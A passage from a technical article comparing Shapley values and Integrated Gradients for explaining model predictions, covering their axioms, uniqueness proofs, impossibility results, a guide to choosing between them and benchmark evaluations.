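The paper also tests the idea on models that match text to images, using grids of four photographs and a caption that names objects in them. The score is the share of interaction that links each word to the correct photograph, and random guessing scores 0.25. When the caption named all four objects, three ordinary attribution methods for the CLIP model scored 0.25 because they give each image region the same number for every word. The corresponding meta-attributions scored between 0.84 and 0.90. Two existing interaction methods scored 0.79 and 0.86, so most of the gain comes from reporting interactions at all.

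### Baselines that imitate coalitions

Liu and colleagues try to bring IG closer to the Shapley value by changing the baselines. Their method, Shapley Integrated Gradients, draws a coalition size between 0 and n − 1, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley weights, and then picks that many features at random. These features take their actual values in the baseline, and the others take a default value. The method runs IG from this baseline to the input, repeats this for many coalitions and averages the attributions.

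For x1x2² at (1, 1) with a default of zero, the method does move towards the Shapley values. Half of the baselines are (0, 0), for which IG gives (1/3, 2/3). A quarter are (1, 0), where only x2 changes, so x2 receives 1. The other quarter are (0, 1), where only x1 changes, so x1 receives 1. The average is (5/12, 7/12), halfway between IG's attributions from (0, 0) and the Shapley values, (1/2, 1/2).

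Liu and colleagues tested the approximation in GridWorld, a simple maze in which an agent collects rewards. The players were 12 or 20 possible moves, and a small neural network approximated the reward for each set of moves. Over ten runs in each of four settings, the new method's ranking of the players was closer to the true Shapley ranking than IG's was with a random, zero or mean baseline. They acknowledge that some error remains because the method samples only some coalitions and still uses IG to approximate the marginal contributions.

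The method is also less accurate when features have individual effects. A feature that already has its actual value in the baseline receives no attribution, so its individual effect counts in only some of the samples. For x1 + x1x2² at (1, 1), the average attributions are 7/6 and 7/12, a ratio of 2:1. IG with a zero baseline gives 4/3 and 2/3, also 2:1, whereas the Shapley values are 3/2 and 1/2, a ratio of 3:1. Liu and colleagues aim to reproduce the relative sizes of the Shapley values, but in this example the method comes no closer than ordinary IG. Their GridWorld test would not detect this, because it compares only rankings and all three methods rank x1 first.

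## What the axioms prove about each method

For Model B, Integrated Gradients gives (10, −2, 8) and Shapley values give (12, −2, 6), and both add up to the correct total of 16. To choose between such answers, researchers list properties, called axioms, that a reasonable attribution should have, and try to prove that only one method satisfies them all. Completeness is one axiom, and most of the others describe how attributions should respond to a change in the model, the input or the units.

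### The axioms

Sundararajan and Najmi compare the methods using six axioms besides completeness, variants of which come from the cost-sharing literature:

- **Dummy:** a feature that the model never uses receives zero. In f = y², a feature x receives nothing.
- **Linearity:** the attributions of a weighted sum of models are the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. If two models attribute 4 and 6 to income, their average attributes 5.
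- **Symmetry:** two features receive equal attributions if swapping them never changes the output and they have the same input value and the same baseline value. In x1x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, each receives 1/2.
- **Affine scale invariance:** changing a feature's units or zero point leaves the attributions unchanged, provided that the user converts the baseline and the model too. Temperature receives the same attribution in Celsius and Fahrenheit.
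- **Demand monotonicity:** if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its attribution. In x1x2 with a zero baseline, raising x1 from 1 to 2 while x2 stays at 1 raises its attribution from 1/2 to 1.
- **Proportionality:** if the model depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the feature values. For (x1 + x2)² at (3, 1), the output of 16 splits into 12 and 4.

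Sundararajan and colleagues use two further axioms to criticise older methods. Sensitivity requires that if an input differs from the baseline in only one feature and the output also differs, that feature receives a non-zero attribution. The plain gradient fails this test because it can be zero where the model's output has saturated. Implementation invariance requires that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions, which Deep SHAP does not guarantee.

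Baseline Shapley and IG both satisfy completeness, dummy, linearity, symmetry, affine scale invariance and sensitivity. Both also satisfy implementation invariance, but IG does so only if the gradient exists almost everywhere on the line it integrates along. The minimum at (3, 3) does not meet this condition. Only Baseline Shapley satisfies demand monotonicity, and only IG satisfies proportionality.

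### Demand monotonicity and proportionality

IG violates demand monotonicity on min(x1, x2). With a zero baseline, it attributes the whole output to the smaller feature. If x2 = 1, raising x1 from 0.5 to 2 doubles the output but lowers x1's attribution from 0.5 to 0.

Baseline Shapley attributes 0.25 to x1 and then 0.5. It always satisfies this axiom, because raising a feature changes the output only at the corners where that feature is present, and each of its marginal contributions rises or stays the same.

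IG also breaks the axiom on a smooth function that is close enough to the minimum, so the kink in the minimum does not explain the failure. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) replaces every ReLU in a network with a smooth curve called softplus. As the curve approaches ReLU, the IG attributions approach those of the original network, if that network is smooth at almost every point on the line.

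Baseline Shapley breaks proportionality on (x1 + x2)³ at (5, 1), where it gives x1 170 and x2 46 instead of the proportional 180 and 36. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn explain the axiom with an investment whose return depends only on the total invested, so each investor's payout should be proportional to their contribution. They admit that the axiom seems more natural for investments than for machine learning, where a model rarely adds up raw features such as age and income.

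The axiom covers more models when combined with affine scale invariance. Rescaling the features turns any weighted sum into a plain sum, so the attributions must be proportional to weight × value. This applies to every logistic regression, with or without a constant term, because the model is a function of the weighted sum in both cases.

### Uniqueness results from cost sharing

For a game in which each player is either present or absent, only the Shapley value satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry. Shapley proved this in 1953, and *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) restates the theorem. Linearity allows each coalition's dividend to be divided separately, dummy gives nothing to players outside the coalition, and symmetry and completeness give each member an equal share.

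The four axioms allow more methods when features are continuous. In Model B, if each switch is either 0 or 1, the interaction is 12z1z3. Swapping z1 and z3 doesn't change it, so symmetry requires an equal split between them. If the switches can also take values between 0 and 1, the interaction is 12z1z3², which does change when they are swapped. Symmetry then no longer applies, and infinitely many methods satisfy all four axioms.

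Sundararajan and Najmi therefore add further axioms and state two uniqueness results:

- Baseline Shapley is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry and demand monotonicity.
- IG is the only method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry and proportionality.

These results imply that no method can satisfy both completeness and all six axioms, because a complete method that satisfies the first five must be Baseline Shapley, which violates proportionality.

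Both results rest on theorems that Friedman and Moulin proved in 1999 for cost-sharing problems. Sundararajan and Najmi convert an attribution problem into two problems that meet the restrictions of cost sharing:

1. Affine scale invariance allows them to shift each feature so that its baseline is zero, and to reverse its sign if the input lies below the baseline.
2. They add a linear function steep enough that the output never falls when any feature rises.
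3. Linearity allows them to subtract the attributions of the added function afterwards.

In Model A, only the term −x2 lowers the output. Adding x2 cancels that term and leaves 1 + 2x1 + 4x1x3, which has attributions (12, 0, 6). The function x2 alone has attributions (0, 2, 0), and subtracting these gives Model A's attributions, (12, −2, 6).

Neither theorem's list of axioms includes completeness, which Sundararajan and Najmi regard as part of the attribution problem itself. Both theorems still need it, since a method that gives every feature zero for every model satisfies all the listed axioms, including demand monotonicity and proportionality.

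With completeness included, a short calculation shows how the axioms lead to IG. The interaction in Model B has the form x1x2², which is a combination of powers of sums:

x1x2² = [(x1 + 2x2)³ − 2(x1 + x2)³ + x1³ − 6x2³] / 6

The function x1x2² can be written as [(x1 + 2x2)³ − 2(x1 + x2)³ + x1³ − 6x2³]/6, and the axioms determine the attributions for each term. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, (x1 + 2x2)³ is 27. Proportionality and affine scale invariance split it in the ratio 1:2, giving 9 to x1 and 18 to x2. They split (x1 + x2)³, which is 8, into 4 and 4. Dummy and completeness assign x1³ to x1 and x2³ to x2. By linearity, x1 receives (9 − 8 + 1)/6 = 1/3 and x2 receives (18 − 8 − 6)/6 = 2/3, the same as under IG. Every polynomial can be written as a similar combination.

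### Lundberg and Lee's theorem

Lundberg and Lee use a different set of axioms, based on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young. They state that, for a given mapping from the switches to model inputs, only one additive explanation model has these three properties:

- **Local accuracy:** the constant and the attributions of the present features add up to the prediction.
- **Missingness:** a feature that is absent from the original input receives zero.
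- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that a feature's marginal contribution rises or stays the same in every coalition, its attribution does not fall.

The attributions in this explanation model are the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee conclude that any method not based on Shapley values violates local accuracy or consistency.

Models A and B show that IG can violate consistency. The marginal contributions of x1 are the same in both models because the models agree at every corner. Consistency therefore requires x1 to have the same attribution in both, but IG gives it 12 in Model A and 10 in Model B. This counts against IG only if a feature's contribution means its effect at the corners. If the outputs between the corners also matter, x1's contribution does differ between the models.

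Young's theorem also requires symmetry, which Lundberg and Lee claimed was redundant because consistency implies it. Sundararajan and Najmi disproved this with a method that satisfies all three properties but always adds the features in the same order, giving each its marginal contribution. For x1x2x3 at (1, 1, 1) with a baseline of zero, the order 1, 2, 3 gives attributions of (0, 0, 1), whereas the Shapley values are 1/3 each. Consistency only compares one feature's attribution across two models, so it cannot force a method to give interchangeable features in the same model equal attributions.

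*Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Amsterdam, also gives a counterexample, then proves the theorem with symmetry restored as a fourth property. It also uses corrected weights, because the formula printed with the original theorem includes the factorial of −1 for the coalition of all features. Lundberg and Lee do not appear to have replied in print. The correction does not change any Shapley value, but local accuracy, missingness and consistency alone do not justify using Shapley values.

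### Symmetry and the straight line

In the original argument for IG, Sundararajan and colleagues first claim that only path methods, which add up gradients along some path from the baseline to the input, satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. They then claim that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

The argument for the symmetry claim is that if one of two features moves ahead of the other along the path, some symmetric function will give one of them a larger attribution. For x1x2 at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, suppose x1 follows α² and x2 follows α. Then x1 receives 2/3 and x2 receives 1/3, although the features are interchangeable. On the straight line, each receives 1/2.

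Sundararajan and colleagues note that Baseline Shapley also satisfies every axiom in their argument if a method may average over several paths, since it averages over the n! paths that change one feature at a time. The theorem therefore excludes Baseline Shapley only because it allows a single path. They prefer IG for other reasons, including that it needs less computation and that Baseline Shapley may evaluate the model on unrealistic inputs at the corners.

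Symmetry does not uniquely determine the straight line, even among methods that use a single path. Lerma and Lucas (2021), in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, point out that the axiom applies only to features with the same baseline value and the same input value. A method can therefore satisfy the axiom by using the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others.

A path method can preserve symmetry without following IG's straight line. One example moves each feature along α raised to the power of 1 plus the size of its change. For x1x2 at (1, 1), both features follow α² and receive 1/2 each. At (1, 3), x1 follows α² and x2 follows α⁴, so x1 receives 1 and x2 receives 2, whereas IG gives 1.5 to each. Lerma and Lucas call their own counterexample artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line without a justification.

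Researchers use other paths in practice. Kapishnikov and colleagues prove that two symmetric features receive equal attributions whenever their values are equal at every point of the path, so they describe Guided IG as symmetry-preserving. However, its path depends on the model, so linearity can fail.

Lerma and Lucas also correct the proof of completeness. Even if a function is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, integrating the gradient can miss some of the function's change. Cantor's staircase climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so the integral is zero. Completeness holds if the function's rate of change is bounded, as it is in common networks, and the gradient exists at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

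### Why cost-sharing proofs do not carry over directly

The claim about path methods relies on a theorem that Friedman proved in 2004 for cost sharing. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, found that the theorem's assumptions do not hold for neural networks. It assumes that the cost function is smooth and never falls when demand rises, and that nobody receives a negative share. A network's output can fall when a feature rises, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, which admits methods that the theorem excludes.

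One such method uses a path that moves backwards. For x1x2 with the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 0), the path from (0, 0) to (0, 1), then (1, 1), then (1, 0) gives the attributions (1, −1). They satisfy completeness, but x2 receives −1 even though it is at its baseline value. The method also satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance, but no average over paths that move only forwards can produce these attributions.

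Affine scale invariance does not exclude all such paths. Lundstrom and colleagues construct one that also satisfies this axiom, although it circles the unit square once before following the diagonal. It gives attributions of (−2/3, 5/3) for the function x1x2² at (1, 1).

The same gap affects Sundararajan and Najmi's reduction to cost sharing, which assumes only linearity and affine scale invariance. A one-feature method that returns f(baseline) − f(input), instead of f(input) − f(baseline), satisfies both axioms. For f(x) = x with baseline 0 and input 1, it returns −1, which is not a valid cost share.

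Lundstrom and colleagues close the gap with another axiom, non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as the features move from their baseline values towards their actual values. With this axiom, the reduction works. They also prove that a method satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average over paths on which no feature moves backwards. Baseline Shapley and IG are both such averages. The result extends to ReLU networks if the paths do not run along kinks. It is still an open question whether every method that satisfies the original axioms alone is an average over some set of paths.

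### Repaired characterisations of Integrated Gradients

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn use these results to characterise IG in four ways:

| Methods considered | Axioms that single out IG |
|---|---|
| Single paths on which no feature moves backwards | Symmetry, affine scale invariance |
| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity, proportionality |
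| All methods with a baseline | Completeness, linearity, dummy, non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity |
| All methods with a baseline, for smooth models with a Taylor expansion | Division of products by their exponents, continuity of Taylor approximations |

In the characterisation by symmetry, affine scale invariance rules out the alternative paths that Lerma and Lucas found. Rescaling can turn any baseline into all zeros and any input into all ones, so the path must have the same shape in every case. All features then have equal baseline values and equal input values, so symmetry requires them to move together, which gives the straight line. The path with exponents violates affine scale invariance. If x2 is measured in units three times as large, the input (1, 3) becomes (1, 1), and the attributions change from (1, 2) to (1.5, 1.5).

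Symmetric monotonicity requires that if one feature's gradient is at least as large as another's at every point, its attribution per unit of change must also be at least as large, even if the two features belong to different models. In (x1 + x2)³, both features have the same gradient everywhere, so their attributions per unit must be equal. At (5, 1), IG gives each feature 36 per unit, but Baseline Shapley gives 34 per unit to x1 and 46 to x2.

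Symmetric monotonicity resembles Lundberg and Lee's consistency, and in 1985 Young used monotonicity to characterise both the Shapley value and the Aumann-Shapley method. Consistency defines a feature's contribution as the change in output when the feature is switched on at the corners of the box, while symmetric monotonicity uses the gradient throughout the box. Much of the disagreement between the methods is therefore already present in these definitions.

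The characterisation by exponents provides the least independent support for IG because it assumes IG's rule for products. It then extends the rule to other smooth functions by requiring the attributions of increasingly accurate Taylor approximations to converge to those of the function. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider Shapley's equal split of a term such as x1¹⁰⁰x2 naive, but a user who treats features only as present or absent has no reason to agree. They think it unlikely that a single best method exists, and treat the distinctive axioms as a guide to when IG is preferable.

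### Changes of coordinates inside a network

Another argument for IG comes from research on the inner workings of networks, which attributes the activations in one layer to those in an earlier layer. A layer's activations form a vector, which researchers can describe in many coordinate systems. If one axis points along the change from the baseline to the actual activations, and the others are at right angles to it, only the coordinate along the first axis changes. That coordinate should receive all the credit, whichever coordinates the researcher used to define the method.

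For example, let f = (x1 + x2)(x1 − x2)², where the activations (x1, x2) change from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The sum x1 + x2 rises from 0 to 2, and the difference x1 − x2 is zero at both ends. IG attributes zero to the difference because it stays zero along IG's straight-line path. Baseline Shapley's paths pass through (1, 0) or (0, 1), where the difference is 1 or −1. Integrating the gradients along either path attributes −2/3 to the difference and 2/3 to the sum. If the sum and the difference were the features, Baseline Shapley would attribute zero to the difference, so its attributions depend on the choice of coordinates.

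The argument that only IG passes this test starts from Friedman's theorem about averages over paths. If any path in the average leaves the straight line, one can construct a function for which that path gives credit to a sideways direction and no other path gives negative credit to cancel it. All the paths must therefore follow the line. For neural networks, the argument also needs non-decreasing positivity or a similar axiom, because it relies on Friedman's theorem.

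The requirement makes sense only when the coordinates are arbitrary. A loan applicant's age and income are separate quantities, and an explanation doesn't need to be in terms of a mixture of the two. Even inside a network, a layer of ReLU units treats each coordinate separately, so the original coordinates have a special role.

Consistency under changes of coordinates also has a drawback. For any single input, the direction of the activation vector can always receive all the credit, so finding directions that the network reuses requires attributions for many inputs.

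### Whether completeness is worth requiring

Some researchers reject completeness. They think no sensible method can divide a joint effect into shares that add up to the total, and that nobody needs such a method. They raise the same objection to Shapley values in ordinary games. They also see no reason why the gradient near the baseline should affect the explanation of an input far from it.

Defenders reply that completeness gives attributions a scale. Without it or a similar constraint, a method could double every attribution, or set them all to zero, and still satisfy linearity, dummy and symmetry.

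A method can also fix the scale of its attributions without completeness. Ablation, for example, replaces one feature with its baseline value and records how much the output changes. For Model A, this gives the same numbers as gradient times input: 18, −2 and 12. Their sum exceeds the total change in output because removing either x1 or x3 removes the whole interaction, but each number is still the correct effect of removing that feature alone. Completeness is necessary for treating the numbers as shares of a total, such as an insurance premium, but not for measuring the effect of removing one feature at a time.

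Giving up completeness also weakens the case for both methods, because their uniqueness theorems either include completeness as an axiom or use another assumption that implies it.

### What uniqueness leaves open

A uniqueness theorem applies only after the user has chosen how to represent absent features. Shapley's axioms and Lundberg and Lee's properties concern the value function v and hold for any v, so they do not guarantee that the attributions have the corresponding properties for the model f.

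Sundararajan and Najmi show this with the model 100x + y, using the conditional expectation as the value function. The data are three equally common points, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The attribution to y is about 16.1 at (1, 0) and about −7.9 at (1, 1). Raising y raises the output but lowers y's attribution, so demand monotonicity fails for the model, even though these are the only Shapley values for that value function.

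A reported counterexample to linearity changes the set of features between explanations. It uses only y to explain y², only x to explain x, and both to explain y² + x. If both features are included throughout, the attribution to y is 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to its attribution of 13.25 for y² + x. Linearity therefore holds as long as the set of features stays the same.

Baseline Shapley still satisfies dummy, linearity and demand monotonicity when its attributions are averaged over a distribution of baselines. Symmetry then also requires that distribution to be symmetric in the two features. For the model x1 + x2 at the input (2, 2), if the baselines average 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, the attributions are 2 and 1.

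Sundararajan and Najmi's two results are more specific than the general theorem about games, because they specify how the method uses a baseline and their axioms apply to f itself. The user must still choose the baseline. For Model A at (3, 2, 1), both methods give (12, −2, 6) with a baseline of zeros and (12, −1, 0) with a baseline of ones. Both answers satisfy completeness and every axiom that the two methods share, so those axioms do not determine which baseline to use.

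## Choosing a method and checking its output

Before choosing a method, a user has to decide what the explanation should measure. For some common questions, neither Shapley values nor Integrated Gradients (IG) is suitable, because no complete attribution can answer them reliably.

### Questions that attributions cannot answer

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau and colleagues consider a user who sees only the attributions and wants to know how the model behaves near the input, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Here, "linear" means that if the model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. This is a narrower meaning than in the linearity axiom. Baseline Shapley and IG both meet these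 conditions.

Any rule for answering the question from the attributions has two success rates, one for models in which the output rises and one for models in which it falls. By the theorem, these rates add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than a coin toss. The result requires a moderately rich class of models, a condition neural networks easily meet.

A feature's attribution does not determine how the output responds to a small change in that feature. For example, the single-feature models 2x and 8x − 2x² both equal 0 at x = 0 and 6 at x = 3, so with a zero baseline both methods attribute 6 to x in each model. But at x = 3 the first model has a slope of 2 and the second has a slope of −4, so raising x slightly raises the first output and lowers the second.

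The theorem affects three common uses of attributions:

- describing how sensitive the model is to a feature near the input
- recourse, which means advising a person how to change a feature to get a better decision
- detecting whether the model relies on a spurious feature, such as a hospital's watermark on an X-ray.

A feature can have zero attribution even when a small change in it would change the prediction. For the model 3x − x² with a baseline of 0, x has an attribution of 0 at x = 3, but the slope there is −3.

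This is a worst-case result, so it does not prove that attributions mislead users about most models. In a linear model, dividing a feature's attribution by its change from the baseline gives the feature's weight, which describes how the model responds to that feature everywhere. In any smooth model, the gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes in the input. For larger changes, the user can run the model on the changed input. Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that once the task is clearly defined, such repeated runs can outperform many complex attribution methods. For example, to find out whether an extra 5,000 dollars of income would reverse an applicant's refusal, the user can run the model once with the higher income, without computing an attribution.

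Attributions still answer the question they were designed for, which is how to divide the difference between two outputs among the features.

### A decision procedure

Five questions help to choose between the methods:

1. Is the model differentiable, and can the user obtain its gradients? If not, IG is unavailable and the user needs Shapley values.
2. How many features are there? For 15 features, exact Shapley values need 32,768 outputs, which a fast model can produce. With many more features, the user needs a shortcut for the type of model, a sample of coalitions, or larger features made by merging. IG avoids this problem.
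3. Are half-present inputs meaningful? Half an income is still an income, but nobody is half a smoker. If intermediate values have no meaning, the model's behaviour there should not affect the explanation, and Shapley values are the better choice.
4. Are mixed inputs realistic? Baseline Shapley combines actual values with baseline values, which can produce an 18-year-old with 20 years of work experience. The user can merge such features or use the conditional expectation. IG also evaluates unusual inputs, so it is an alternative only if the points on its line are more plausible.
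5. Does the user want to know about switching features off or about scaling them down? Shapley values suit the first purpose and IG suits the second.

If the first four answers leave both methods available, the fifth decides between them. That answer can change the ranking, as it does when the exponent of x3 in Model B is raised from 2 to 5. At (3, 2, 1), the Shapley values are then (12, −2, 6), which rank x1 first, and the IG attributions are (8, −2, 10), which rank x3 first. Setting x1 to zero lowers the output by 18 and setting x3 to zero lowers it by 12, so x1 matters more when inputs are switched off. Halving x1 lowers the output by 9, but halving x3 lowers it by about 11.6, so x3 matters more when inputs are scaled down.

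If the fifth answer is a reason to use IG but the model has no useful gradient, one can split each feature into several steps and add up the Shapley values of the steps, as Belahcen and Mussard do. This gives some weight to intermediate values without requiring gradients.

### A tree-based credit model

An ensemble of decision trees that predicts loan defaults has no useful gradient, so the user needs Shapley values, which the exact algorithm for trees calculates quickly. Sarpong and Commey recommend averaging over baselines by default. When features are correlated for structural reasons, for example because one column is a function of another, they recommend also discussing the conditional version.

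Credit models also have to respect knowledge about lending. For example, one more late payment should never lower the predicted risk of default. Chen and colleagues argue in *Why Groups Matter* that explanations should do the same. If an extra late payment never lowers the model's predicted risk, Baseline Shapley guarantees that it never lowers the attribution to the late-payment count, whereas IG does not. Several counts of late payments should be merged into one feature, because the sum of their Shapley values can depend on how the lender records them.

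Correlated features cause a further problem when the lender retrains the model. Two equally accurate models can rely on different members of a correlated pair, such as age and length of employment. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that, in this case, no feature ranking can be faithful, stable and complete ("complete" here describes the ranking, not the sum of the attributions). A ranking faithful to each model must change when the models rely on different features, so it cannot be stable. The main reason given for refusing an applicant could therefore change after routine retraining. Merging the correlated features or reporting them as tied avoids a distinction that the data do not support.

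### An image network

IG is the practical choice for pixels because a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels contains about 150,000 numbers, and a network that classifies it usually has gradients. To see how hiding parts of the image changes the prediction, a user can divide the image into 12 patches and compute their exact Shapley values with only 4,096 runs of the network.

Sarpong and Commey call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or mean image. The 2020 comparison of image baselines found no single best choice, so it provides less support for such a firm rule. Comparing at least two baselines is safer.

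### A language model's tokens

When explaining a language model's prediction, the user first has to choose a single number to explain, such as the score of one particular next token (a word or piece of a word). Sarpong and Commey regard attribution for large language models as largely an open problem, partly because the same prompt can produce different answers and the right unit could be a token, a phrase or a whole document. Holding the generated text fixed and explaining its score removes the first difficulty.

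For text, the questions about half-present and mixed inputs don't clearly favor either method, because half of a token's embedding usually corresponds to no word, and removing tokens can leave an ungrammatical sentence. The choice then often depends on the number of units. For a prompt of 10 sentences, exact Shapley values need 1,024 runs, and each input is still made of complete sentences. For thousands of tokens, IG with the attributions summed over each token's embedding is more practical.

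### A comparison of two forecast runs

When a bank's forecast of credit losses changes from one year to the next, the earlier run provides the baseline. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* describes the usual procedure, a "walk", in which an analyst replaces one input at a time and records each change in the forecast. The recorded changes can depend on the order of replacement, and Shapley values remove this dependence.

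With five inputs (the loan portfolio, the economic scenario, the models, the business assumptions and the management adjustments), an exact calculation needs 2⁵ − 2 = 30 additional runs, each mixing old and new inputs. Every mixture has to run and make economic sense. If a new model requires a column that the old portfolio file lacks, for example, the analyst should treat the model and the file as one input.

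Explaining a prediction in finer detail quickly increases the number of model runs. If each of the five inputs has four parts, an exact calculation over all 20 parts needs about a million runs. The Owen value, which keeps the parts of each group together in every order, needs at most 1,150. It needs fewer runs because it divides interactions by a different rule, so the paper advises choosing the groups before looking at any results. IG is an option only for smooth inputs, such as a path of unemployment rates.

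### Checks on the result

The completeness gap, described earlier for IG, is the first check to run because it takes little computation. It is a much weaker check for sampled Shapley values, because even an estimate from a single random order has a gap of zero.

The user can also add an input that the model ignores. Baseline Shapley and IG should both attribute exactly zero to it, and any other result points to an error in the code. This check does not apply to Shapley values computed with the conditional expectation, which can credit features the model does not use.

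A feature that the model uses may have no statistical association with the outcome. *Explainable AI needs formalization* notes that Shapley values and IG both give non-zero attributions to such features, which statisticians call suppressors. Suppose x1 measures a signal of 3 plus background noise of 2, and x2 measures only the noise. The model x1 − x2 recovers the signal by subtracting the noise. At (5, 2) with a zero baseline, the attributions are 5 and −2. The −2 correctly describes the model, but it does not mean that x2 predicts the outcome on its own.

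The third check is to repeat the calculation with a second reasonable baseline. If the main conclusion changes, as it does for x3 in Model A when the baseline changes from zeros to ones, the report has to state which baseline it uses or present both results.

Methods that sample at random need a fourth check, which is to repeat the calculation with different random seeds. If two features change places between repetitions, their relative ranking is unreliable. Standard IG with a fixed baseline has no random element, so the user can instead double the number of steps and see whether the ranking changes.

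### What a removal test measures

The last check is to set a feature to its baseline value and measure the change in output. In Model A, setting x3 to zero lowers the output by 12, although x3's attribution is only 6, because this removes the whole interaction, not just the half attributed to x3.

| Step | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original input | 17 | – |
| Remove x3 | 5 | 12 |
| Then remove x1 | −1 | 6 |
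| Or remove x1 first | −1 | 18 |
| Then remove x3 | −1 | 0 |

Removing both features, in either order, lowers the output by 18, the sum of their attributions (12 and 6). The totals match because neither feature interacts with x2. Testing interacting features together is therefore a fairer check of their attributions than testing each alone.

Ma, Yang and Townsend (2026) prove in *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* that this conflict is general. No rule can guarantee both that each part's attribution equals its removal effect and that the attributions add up to the total. Their method, for images with several colour or infrared channels, gives up the second property. It measures the effect of removing each position while the rest of the image stays unchanged, then uses Shapley values to divide that effect among the position's channels.

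Ma and colleagues tested their method on photographs of birds and two sets of satellite images. They deleted or restored the highest-ranked parts of each image first and measured the effect on the network's output. Their method scored better than IG, Deep SHAP and Kernel SHAP on all three data sets, with both mean and zero baselines. This is partly because the deletion test favors methods that calculate the effects of removal.

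Removal tests also evaluate the model only at the corners. They give identical results for Models A and B, so they cannot show whether IG was right to attribute 8 units to x3 in Model B instead of 6. Halving features would reveal the difference between the models, but that test favours IG in the same way that removal favours Shapley values.

### A test inside a language model

A sparse autoencoder rewrites a network's internal activations as a long list of features, most of which are zero for any one text. Researchers try to interpret these features individually. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested whether attributions identify the features that influence a language model.

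In one experiment, researchers used GPT-2 Small, a model with 124 million parameters, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. On sentences from film reviews, they trained two classifiers to predict from these features whether a review was positive, and calculated attributions for the classifiers' scores. They then changed one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured the change in its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

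The first classifier computed a linear score and then converted it to a probability. For that score, SHAP, IG and gradient times input, with the input measured from the same baseline, all reduce to weight × (value − baseline). They therefore agreed perfectly, which confirms the calculation but does not show which method is better. The second classifier was a small neural network that used 116 features, and the rank correlations between the three methods ranged from 0.42 to 0.80. Some of this disagreement may come from approximation, because the SHAP values were computed with the package's DeepExplainer.

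The table shows the rank correlations between the 116 features' attributions, averaged over sentences, and their measured effects. An asterisk marks correlations that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Classifier | Score for each feature | Size of effect | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, IG, gradient times input | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Linear | Classifier's weight | 0.096 | 0.410* |
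| Neural network | SHAP | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Neural network | IG | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP and IG predicted the size of the effects equally well, though only weakly, and did not predict their direction, possibly because the attributions were averaged over sentences. In the linear classifier, a feature's attribution is weight × (value − mean) if the baseline is the mean. This is positive for some sentences and negative for others, and its average is almost zero. The sign of the average therefore depends mostly on chance, even though the sign of the weight is the same for every sentence.

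Attributions for individual sentences matched the direction of the measured effects better than averaged attributions did, but their correlations with those effects were still low. Among features active in a sentence, the correlation was 0.144 for the linear classifier and 0.094 for the neural network, compared with −0.311 and −0.438 for the averaged attributions.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew the source of the change. In some they added a clause expressing a sentiment, and in others they deleted the only word that expressed one. They then measured how reliably the attributions ranked features that had changed above features that had not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.792 for additions and 0.520 for deletions. Deletions probably scored lower because deleting a word returns its features to near zero, which is close to their usual baseline,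 so both methods give them small attributions.

The low correlations show that agreement between attribution methods is poor evidence of a causal effect in the language model. They do not prove that the attributions misdescribe the classifiers, because the interventions measure GPT-2's choice of words, and a feature can help a classifier recognise sentiment without affecting what GPT-2 writes next.

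### A benchmark with known answers

Katakam's benchmark, cited earlier for comparing IG with gradient times input, also includes SHAP, LIME and a new method, AGOP-IxG, which filters the gradient to keep directions that matter across the training data. Each of the three artificial tasks has 5,000 rows and 20 features, of which five or six affect the outcome. The table gives each method's rank correlation with the "true" attributions, averaged over four repetitions.

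| Method | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP-IxG | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| IG | 0.559 | 0.403 | 0.432 |
| Gradient times input | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |

SHAP scored higher than IG on every task but took about 33 seconds, compared with 2 for IG. SHAP averaged over 200 training rows while IG used only the mean as its baseline, so the comparison does not isolate the difference between their rules for dividing interactions. On the nonlinear tasks, the "true" attributions also come from gradient times input, which follows neither rule.

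All the methods gave some credit to the irrelevant features. On the interaction task, these features received 50 per cent of the total absolute attribution from SHAP and 53 per cent from IG. Some of this credit may be correct, because the network had probably learned to use irrelevant features to memorise random errors in the training labels, on which it reached 100 per cent accuracy. A benchmark based on the process that generated the data cannot distinguish good explanations of such a network from bad ones.

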